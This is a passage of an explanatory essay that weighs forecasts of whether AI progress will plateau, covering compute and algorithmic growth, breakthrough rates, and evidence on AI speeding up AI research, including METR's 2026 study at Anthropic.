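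Ord also stresses that the returns to compute are poor, saying in an interview with 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much compute. If the same ratio holds for effective compute, a halving takes about 5 years at today's growth, 9 years in the second row of the table and 17 in the third. These poor returns aren't a further reason to expect a plateau, because the logarithm in the growth account already includes them and AI has made its recent progress despite them.

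### A forecast from OpenAI's budget

The table treats compute and algorithms as separate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link them. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that algorithms improve according to a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1-β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute researchers use for experiments. A positive β means that good ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Eventually the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, so algorithms can't keep improving at a constant percentage rate unless experiment compute keeps growing. Whitfill and colleagues note that OpenAI's compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model this implies that the two growth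 rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon.

To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same algorithms and differ mainly in compute. The horizon rose at a similar rate in both families over about four orders of magnitude of compute. A tenfold increase in effective compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. The largest models did slightly worse than this pattern predicts, which could be an early sign of diminishing returns. The researchers do not consider the test decisive because of this shortfall and because it covers only two families.

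The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. It assumes that growth then continues at the end-of-decade rate. AI would reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, four years later than if the old trend had held. At 80% reliability, a one-month horizon would come seven years late. The delay is longer for harder milestones because AI has further to go when growth slows. If returns to compute are diminishing, as results from the largest Llama and Qwen models suggest, the delays would be longer. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive seven years late instead of two.

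None of these curves has a ceiling. The horizon keeps growing exponentially in the main forecast, only with a longer doubling time.

The dates are already outdated because Whitfill and colleagues started from METR's old doubling time of seven months. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is about a working week, and at the current rate the best models would reach a month in 2027.

This also casts doubt on the proportional rule. The horizon's growth rate roughly doubled after 2024, but training compute grew no faster than before. If the horizon responds to compute as Whitfill and colleagues measured, effective compute would have had to grow about 160-fold a year to produce the recent pace, with algorithms alone contributing more than 30-fold. Either algorithms improved far more than usual when reasoning models arrived, or the new training methods get more out of each unit of compute. In both cases,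 something besides the amount of compute changed the speed of progress, and it could do so again in either direction.

The model also leaves out research by AI. Experimental compute is its only input to better algorithms, which rules out a rapid acceleration driven by automated researchers. Whitfill and colleagues tested a version in which human researchers matter too. In that version, halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

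### What would have to stop

Jin and colleagues define the end of their third wave as the point when growth falls to a tenth of its peak rate. For capability growth to slow that much, effective compute could grow by at most about 31 percent a year. If spending stayed flat, cheaper chips alone would increase it by 49 percent a year. So even without further algorithmic progress, spending on training would have to shrink by about 12 percent a year, or chips would have to improve more slowly than they do now.

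A plateau for technical and economic reasons therefore requires several things to happen at once. Spending has to stop growing, which is likely by the early 2030s. Chips have to stop getting much better, which might happen in the second half of that decade. Algorithms also have to stop improving, and none of these forecasts includes a date for that. The AI100 panel expects algorithms to keep improving in the near term, with AI advancing through smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason as scaling becomes too expensive.

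A plateau could also occur if extra compute stopped making models better. Epoch AI looked for signs of this in 2025 and found little. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, one of the first models known to have used much more training compute than GPT-4, scored about 20 percent higher than GPT-4o on a test of PhD-level science questions, roughly the gain expected from earlier models. But scaling might fail for particular abilities even if it works on average. Models have so far shown no improvement with scale on some tasks, so forecasters have no trend they can use to estimate how much compute those tasks would need.

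### Slowing down on purpose

People may also decide to slow AI down before any input runs out. Epoch AI lists tighter regulation and a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons its trends could break. AI companies paused some of their own training in 2026 over safety concerns. Constantin reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. If such votes make sites hard to find, electricity for AI could become scarce even where there is no shortage of fuel or generators.

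A short pause hardly changes the trend. At 14 ECI points a year, a month without progress sets a developer back about one point, some of which it can recover afterwards with the chips that arrived during the pause. A lasting cap would have a much larger effect. If governments froze the size of training runs but researchers kept improving algorithms threefold a year, progress would continue at about 41 percent of its present speed.

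A freeze on all compute for AI research, including experiments, would be far more severe: in the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes human researchers, it would eventually cut the horizon's growth rate by about 90 percent. That would be close to a plateau, even if chips kept improving and money didn't run out. But the freeze would have to cover every leading developer and last for years, whereas the pauses in 2026 were decisions by individual companies about their own models.

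## Does a plateau depend on there being no new breakthrough?

Jin and colleagues and Ge and colleagues both forecast a plateau on the condition that no breakthrough comes first. Their argument has three premises:

- Every technique eventually stops producing improvements.
- The techniques behind today's AI are close to that point.
- No successor will arrive in time to take over.

Jin and colleagues don't believe the last premise, that there will be no new breakthrough. They expect one before the current wave runs out, because they think each new wave has begun before the previous one ended. Their dates support this for the third wave, which began 11 years before the second ended, but not for the second, which began two years after the first ended.

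Ge and colleagues point out that if the gains from every technique run out, the opposite forecast also depends on breakthroughs, since METR's exponential trend can continue only as long as new ones keep coming.

### How S-curves add up to an exponential

Growth can be exponential for decades even if every technique behind it levels off. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper about reading DNA, describes the long exponential trends in computer hardware as the sum of many S-curves, one for each innovation.

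Suppose a new technique reaches its midpoint every ten years, starting in year 0. The first has a ceiling of 10, and each later ceiling is ten times the one before. All the techniques have a time scale w of two years. The totals are as follows:

| Year | New techniques keep coming | None after the third |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 | 67 |
| 15 | 184 | 178 |
| 20 | 681 | 609 |
| 25 | 1,852 | 1,034 |
| 30 | 6,821 | 1,103 |
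| 35 | 18,529 | 1,109 |

The total grows about tenfold per decade if new techniques keep arriving steadily, but it is nearly flat by year 25 if there is no fourth technique. At year 20, when the third technique is growing fastest, the two totals differ by only about a tenth. A forecaster could fit an S-curve perfectly to the third technique at that point and still not know whether a fourth would follow.

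Hard disks are an example of a technology whose successor was late. A disk stores data in tiny magnetic regions, and engineers increased its capacity mainly by shrinking them. If the regions get too small, ordinary heat can flip them and erase the data. Perpendicular recording, in which the regions stand upright, reached the market in 2005 and postponed the problem. The next technique briefly heats each spot while writing to it, which lets manufacturers use a more stable material. This technique was so difficult to develop that in 2013 some experts still doubted it would work.

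The capacity of the largest hard disk grew by an average of about 28 percent a year from 1957 to 2018, when it reached 15 terabytes. Forecasts at the time put it at 100 terabytes by around 2025, but the largest disk that year held 36 terabytes. Growth had slowed to about 13 percent a year, though it had not reached a plateau, since capacity still more than doubled in those seven years.

The slowdown happened partly because customers were moving to flash memory, which gave manufacturers less reason to invest in disks. The largest flash drive already held 100 terabytes in 2018, so if we measure the capacity of all drives rather than disks alone, the successor to disks arrived on time.

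### Is deep learning nearly exhausted?

Jin and colleagues think that deep learning is approaching its limits because language models state falsehoods as fact, need enormous computing power, learn poorly from small amounts of data and don't understand the physical world. These weaknesses are real, but language models had all of them in 2020 and have improved a great deal since, so they don't show how much further the technique can go.

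Companies have kept increasing training compute and getting better models from it, although Ge and colleagues think that gains from making models larger have run out. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to divide each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into the effects of training compute, methods the whole industry shared at the time, the developer's own methods, and anything particular to that model. Compute accounted for 77 percent of the best model's performance in the first year of data and 88 percent in the last period.

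The exact shares are doubtful. The best early model in the comparison is Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Leaving out GPT-4 probably exaggerates the growth in frontier compute, which Mertens and colleagues put at almost 5,000-fold. The best late model is GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, so the result is weak evidence about the newest training methods.

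Still, nothing in the study suggests that the technique had stopped working by early 2025. But Mertens and colleagues expect frontier progress to slow significantly if compute growth slows.

### What counts as a breakthrough?

The two curve-fitting papers count breakthroughs differently. Jin and colleagues place everything since about 2009 in one deep-learning wave and treat large language models as a natural extension of it. Ge and colleagues treat reasoning training as a separate technology, although it arrived only a few years after the first large language models.

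A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If breakthroughs happen at random but at a constant average rate, they follow what statisticians call a Poisson process, and

chance of no breakthrough in t years = exp(-t/T)

where T is the average time between breakthroughs. A period of 12 years reaches from now to 2038, the middle of the range in which Jin and colleagues expect their plateau. The midpoints of their three waves are on average about 34 years apart. For a shorter interval, one could use the seven years between the transformer, the network design behind most language models, and the first reasoning model. The same problem arises with Intel's chips, which Burg and Ausubel described with either two waves or six.

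| What counts as a breakthrough | Average interval | Chance of none in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| A new wave of AI | 34 years | 70% |
| An advance like the transformer or reasoning training | 7 years | 18% |
| A wave in Intel's chip density, two-wave version | 29 years | 66% |
| A wave in Intel's chip density, six-wave version | 8.4 years | 24% |

These rates are only illustrations. Three waves of AI provide two intervals. Even if new waves arrived at random and at a constant average rate, the 95 percent range for the chance of no new wave would run from about 37 to 96 percent. The seven-year figure comes from a single interval. The rate has probably not been constant, because far more people and money now go into AI research than in the 1960s, while researchers may already have found the easiest ideas.

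A successor also has to grow large enough in time. Suppose a fourth wave is as big and as slow as the third in the fit by Jin and colleagues. If it starts in 2026, it would reach its midpoint in about 2042, but by the early 2030s it would be large enough to replace most of what the third wave loses. The number of new AI systems per year would fall only from 96 at the peak to about 81 in 2033. If the fourth wave starts in 2035, the number would fall to about 34 before recovering. A start after 2040 would be too late to prevent the plateau.

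The wave that starts in 2026 would add only about 10 systems in its first year, no more than the random variation in the yearly count, so a successor could already exist without being visible in the data.

Ge and colleagues' forecast leaves much less time, since their two-part model levels off from July 2026. If breakthroughs came every seven years on average, a plateau that began then would have about an even chance of lasting five years before the next breakthrough. Five years would be a long pause for an AI company, though short compared with the plateau Jin and colleagues describe.

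### A few large steps or many small ones

Progress might not need breakthroughs if small improvements add up fast enough. One well-known estimate is that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out where that gain came from.

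Researchers trained small language models with and without well-known improvements from the period, and measured how much extra compute a model needed to make up for each missing one. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half. The combined gain was 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains, because the improvements' effects partly overlapped.

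The researchers found much larger gains when they compared designs at different scales. Before the transformer, many language models used a design called the LSTM, which processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer can compare all the words directly. In the experiments, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the compute budgets of 2023.

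The other large step, known as Chinchilla scaling, came in 2022. Researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of training data, and that model size and data should grow in proportion.

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Reduction in compute | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
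| Smaller improvements | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

(The factors multiply, so the shares refer to their logarithms. The total is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Better data and improvements that the study missed could explain the difference.)

If this account is right and only the transformer counts as a breakthrough, there has been one in 11 years, which implies a 34 percent chance of none in the next 12. If Chinchilla scaling also counts, that chance falls to 11 percent.

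Algorithms can appear to improve every year without any new ideas, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as companies use more compute. Successive transformers with the same design become about 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but no more efficient when compared with an ordinary transformer. Slower growth in compute would then slow algorithmic progress too, and the threefold yearly gain often assumed in forecasts would not last. A successor to the transformer might also be hard to recognise, because a technique that matters enormously at large scale can look like a modest improvement in a small experiment.

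The weak point is the extrapolation, which, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, extends the results about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The article's author thinks scale-dependent steps and better data both played an important part, but doubts that either can fully explain the measured gains.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author tested how much of the progress in training comes from better data (Patel and Han, 2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*). They took one publicly known training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and tested them on fairly easy questions. Compared with the 2019 versions, the newest data reduced the compute needed for the same performance 12-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Those gains average 51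 percent a year from data and 24 percent from recipes, although not every year's version beat the previous one.

The experiment starts two years after the transformer, so it can't show whether the largest step in the table was that large. It does show that many smaller improvements can add up between large steps. Most of the gain came from better ways of choosing which web pages to train on, which takes a lot of testing but no new theory. Patel and Han warn that better selection has a limit, because most of the collections are drawn from the same copy of the web.

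Neither experiment covers reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the past two years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. That would make it a smaller step than the transformer but a larger one than Chinchilla scaling.

### When would the forecast be wrong?

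If AI keeps improving, defenders of a forecast that it will plateau "unless there is a breakthrough" can call some recent technique a breakthrough and say the forecast never applied. Modis's forecast for Microsoft has the same weakness, because it allowed an exception if the company became a new "species".

Jin and colleagues are less able than Ge and colleagues to excuse a failed forecast by pointing to a new breakthrough. They don't count even large language models as a breakthrough, so they can hardly make an exception for something smaller. Ge and colleagues make an exception for any advance that improves AI about as much as reasoning did. If the only evidence for such an advance is that AI kept improving, no result could prove their forecast wrong.

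To avoid this, a forecaster could define a breakthrough in advance, using a test that doesn't depend on the curve being forecast. For example, a technique might count if it cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability at least tenfold compared with the best earlier method, on the same data and at the scale of the leading models of the time. The transformer would pass, with an estimated 77-fold gain at 2017 scale. Chinchilla scaling would fail, and reasoning training would be borderline.

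The plateau needs a definition too. A forecaster might say that the best ECI score will rise by less than 1.4 points a year, a tenth of its present speed, between 2035 and 2040. There are then four possible outcomes:

| | No breakthrough before 2035 | Breakthrough before 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau from 2035 to 2040 | The forecast was right | The plateau had another cause, such as a shortage of compute |
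| No plateau | The forecast was wrong | The forecast remains untested |

AI companies keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders may be unable to run the test. An independent evaluator with access to the companies' models and training records could run it, preferably soon after a technique appears and before anyone knows how the curve continues.

Forecasters should also say how likely they think a breakthrough is. If a plateau has a 90 percent chance without a breakthrough and no chance with one, the overall chance of a plateau is 63 percent using the 34-year interval and 16 percent using the seven-year interval. Two people who agree about deep learning's limits could therefore make opposite forecasts only because they count breakthroughs differently.

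### Who thinks AI needs a new idea?

Many AI researchers doubt that present methods are enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people with its report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of these, 76 percent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding compute and data to current approaches would lead to AGI, according to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who contributed to the report, criticised companies for investing so much in scale without a comparable effort to understand how their systems work.

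The survey is from early 2025, before most of the progress that has since surprised forecasters. About two thirds of the participants worked at universities, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, and few universities can afford to train the largest models. Academics may therefore underestimate what scale can do, although they also have a smaller financial stake in the answer than people at AI companies.

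Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence because text contains too little information about how the physical world works. He has pointed out that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. LeCun wants to build systems that learn to predict what will happen in the world and use those predictions to plan.

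Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he expects another age of research from 2026 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). His main reason is that today's models generalise much worse than people do to situations unlike those in their training. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a human is 5 to 20 years away. If he is right, the breakthrough could come in time to prevent a plateau in the late 2030s, or it could come several years too late to do so.

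AI companies pay suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) takes this as a sign that AI is not close to learning on the job as people do, since there would otherwise be little point in training it on each of these skills beforehand. But companies might also pay for these environments because doing so is profitable now, even if they expect models that learn better within a few years.

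On the other side, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long argued that compute, plentiful data and a training goal that works at large scale matter far more than clever new methods. Since 2020, language models have acquired many abilities that sceptics expected to require a new approach, which gives his view considerable support. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses the common objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow AI progress but not stop it from accelerating.

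Most of this disagreement is about whether present methods can produce AGI, which is a different question from whether progress will level off. Sutskever expects current methods to keep improving AI even if they never produce a human-like learner. Patel says he is only moderately pessimistic about the short term and extremely optimistic about the long term. A respondent in the AAAI survey could likewise have answered "very unlikely" and still expected the ECI to keep rising throughout the 2030s.

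## Could AI that does AI research keep the curve from flattening?

If further progress depends on new ideas, AI systems might come up with some of them. A logistic forecast leaves out this possibility because it holds the ceiling K and the time scale w fixed however good AI becomes. Fixed values make sense for Verhulst's animals, because a bigger herd doesn't increase its food supply. But better AI can help researchers find better algorithms, so w may shrink and K may rise as AI improves.

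### How automation could bring the plateau forward

A smaller w makes the plateau come sooner if the ceiling stays the same. If AI doubled the pace of the third wave from the start of 2027 but left the ceiling where Jin and colleagues put it, their curve would reach its 2040 level in mid-2033. To postpone the plateau, AI has to raise the ceiling, for example by finding a successor to deep learning that people would have found much later or not at all.

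Even if there is no ceiling, automation may speed up progress only for a while. Suppose AI causes a one-time doubling in the amount of research done per year, and that amount then grows at the same percentage rate as before. Algorithms improve twice as fast at first, but researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so the rate of improvement gradually returns to its old value. If doubling research eventually doubles efficiency, and efficiency normally triples every year, algorithms end up about eight months ahead of where they would have been. For progress to stay faster, AI's contribution to research would have to keep growing.

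### The feedback condition

Better AI can do more research, which leads to better AI, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Whether growth explodes depends on which of these two forces is stronger, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. A simple way to compare them is

software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research input)^r

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, growth speeds up by itself only if the exponent r is greater than 1. This exponent is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work a company gets out of a given set of chips, and cumulative research input is all the research anyone has done so far.

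The reason is that each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the one before. If efficiency more than doubles in the meantime, the same chips can run more than twice as many AI researchers, who finish the larger job in less time. If efficiency less than doubles, they need more time. Each doubling takes 2^(1-r) times as long as the previous one. Here are two examples in which the first doubling takes 12 months:

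| Doubling of cumulative research | Time taken, r = 2 | Efficiency afterwards, r = 2 | Time taken, r = 0.5 | Efficiency afterwards, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 4× | 12 months | 1.4× |
| Second | 6 months | 16× | 17 months | 2× |
| Third | 3 months | 64× | 24 months | 2.8× |
| Fourth | 1.5 months | 256× | 34 months | 4× |

With r = 2, efficiency follows a hyperbola and would become infinite after 24 months. Physical limits would stop it before then, but a great deal could happen first. With r = 0.5, four doublings take more than seven years. Efficiency keeps rising by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. A measure like the ECI, which rises with the logarithm of effective compute, would flatten gradually even though AI was doing all the research. With r = 1, every doubling takes 12 months and growth is exponential.

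Full automation of AI research is therefore not enough to prevent a slowdown. It also matters how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

### Too few chips for experiments

AI researchers can propose ideas and write code, but they still have to test the ideas on chips. If a company's AI researchers double in number and its chips don't, they have to share the same computing power for experiments. A common way to represent this is

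research input = (AI labour)^a × (experiment compute)^(1-a)

where a lies between 0 and 1. With a fixed amount of experiment compute, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes a × r > 1. Suppose r is 1.5. Without the bottleneck, each doubling of cumulative research takes 29 percent less time than the one before. If labour and compute matter equally, so that a is 0.5, each takes 19 percent more, and the acceleration never starts.

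The bottleneck may be less severe than this. More efficient software reduces the computing power many experiments need, and AI might get better at choosing which ones to run. Companies are also still buying more chips every year. But if some experiments only give useful results at the scale of the largest models, smaller ones can't replace them.

Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists set out several models of this kind in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In a note on the paper, published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill write that the least certain link is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models improve. They list data, training compute, experiments and the compute needed to run AI models as possible bottlenecks that could cause an acceleration to die out, but they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They call their calibration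 "very loose" and a first draft, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Ramez Naam is more definite, estimating in a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the threshold is 1, this puts today's loop at about 0.1 to 0.2. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would produce runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also stresses that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, that he could be doing the same, and that better data are needed.

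### What share of AI research does AI do?

The most direct measure comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it does the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, so the measure depends partly on the models' judgement. Naam points out that, on Anthropic's chart, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90 percent of tasks but completes none fully autonomously.

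The share of tasks that Claude leads does not directly show how much faster the work goes. If the 26 percent it leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 35 percent faster. The gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check what it does. The share also can't exceed 100 percent, so its rapid growth must eventually slow, whatever happens to AI progress.

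Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used standard economic models to estimate what this implies for research. Assuming each line of code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa (2026) finds in every model that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

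But some of the extra code may be worth much less. A commenter on Kwa's note points out that if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase is possible only if researchers now write code they would not have bothered with before. Another comment describes this in product development, where a team tests more ideas than it used to but finds good ones about as often.

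Surveys give the highest estimates of how much AI raises productivity, but they are the weakest evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as without AI, The Indian Express reports. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these polls little weight because staff put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor, according to Infobae. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, summarised in METR's *Featured Research*, the median estimate of how much AI had increased the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, though METR doubts those figures too.

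Progress can speed up before any of these measures reaches 100 percent. METR (2026) said Anthropic's February assessment of the risk from automated research overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Naam's evidence about agents working alone has the same limitation, because people working with AI can also drive the feedback loop.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

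From August to October 2026, METR tried to measure the acceleration. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the project. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency and the scores of unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

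METR weighed the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's capability index against other estimates and evidence to reach its overall judgement.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Same index with models from all developers | 1.4× |
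| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2× (1.3× to 3× would not be surprising) |

The lower figure in the third row is the hardest to reconcile with a claim of doubling. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80 percent figure has substantial uncertainty, and METR's team disagreed about how to read the evidence.

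If compute growth did not speed up, algorithms must have improved much faster. In the earlier growth account, compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Doubling the overall pace through algorithms alone would mean raising the yearly efficiency gain to about 45-fold, or three and a half times as many doublings a year. In the German translation of its report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explains that it had thought a large acceleration unlikely because diminishing returns and the dependence on compute would require a remarkable increase in other inputs.

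The true acceleration could also be larger than METR estimates. Some growth rates have risen again recently, and Anthropic's index has sometimes understated the practical effect of a new model. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and a 12-month outlook can't settle what will happen in the 2030s.

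### How Anthropic described the speed-up

Anthropic's public estimates had been more cautious. In August it said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor might plausibly exceed 2 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

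The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. It still matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which include an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly already crossed that threshold.

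Later figures were higher. Zvi Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and Anthropic gave 1.7 with Haiku 5.5.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He defended the redactions, arguing that details of what caused the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That analysis won't be independent, but it could show whether the people with the fullest data also think most of the acceleration comes from AI.

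### Automated researchers in 2027?

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's findings to mean that AI is speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Attributing 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 to AI gives about the same figure. Assuming nobody deliberately slows development much, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which they define as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

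Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of the group had given this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. The new forecast draws on several methods:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of "research taste" (skill at choosing what to study and test) | July or September 2027 |
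| Extrapolation of how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent. Several rely on data from Anthropic or on what staff say about their own productivity, so an error there would shift more than one date. Davidson's date assumes that software improvements can sustain an explosion without more chips, which is the point in dispute.

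Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the group's full model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues took their forecast from only the runs in which this happened. If the model was wrong about how automation speeds up research, those runs could also be wrong about what happens next. The group looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

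The 1.7 estimate is also uncertain. If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up implies a range of 1.2 to 2.6 for the speed-up from AI. The lower end would be close to what many people expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, according to Mowshowitz, and in the spring Todd thought researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much.

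The straight-line extrapolation is harder to dismiss because it doesn't assume any further acceleration. It predicts automated researchers by the end of 2027 if AI keeps improving at its recent rate, so someone who doubts an explosion could still accept the date. But it does assume that the recent rate is real and carries over from well-specified tasks to judgement about research, which METR did not establish.

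### What the disagreement turns on

Naam and the AI Futures Project agree that AI already speeds up AI research, but they differ partly in the evidence they trust. Naam gives a lot of weight to how rarely OpenAI's agents finish longer research tasks without help, while the AI Futures Project relies more on how fast a whole company's models are improving. Both kinds of evidence can be accurate, because an agent that needs frequent help can still save a researcher a lot of time.

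The larger disagreement is about how AI's contribution will change. A 1.7-fold speed-up describes one moment, while the feedback condition concerns how much each further improvement in AI adds. In the calculation above, that speed-up requires efficiency to rise roughly 20-fold a year. If AI's help sustained that rate, progress would be about a quarter faster than before the acceleration, even after growth in compute slowed from fivefold to 1.5-fold a year. But if good ideas are running out quickly, efficiency can't keep rising that fast unless AI takes over more of the research or becomes much better at it.

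Repeated measurements would help separate these possibilities. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI's speed-up was a factor of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. If the factor kept climbing through 2027 without faster growth in compute, that would be strong evidence that the loop is getting stronger. The rise would have to appear at several companies, since one developer can also speed up by catching up with its rivals. If the factor stayed near 1.7 or fell, the speed-up would look more like a one-off gain from a new tool.

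Even with automated researchers in 2027, AI progress could still plateau in the late 2030s. If r is below 1, or if experiments hold back the research, the automated researchers could make many years' worth of discoveries in a short time and then find new ones increasingly slowly. AI would become much more capable than Jin and colleagues expect, but its progress might flatten sooner.
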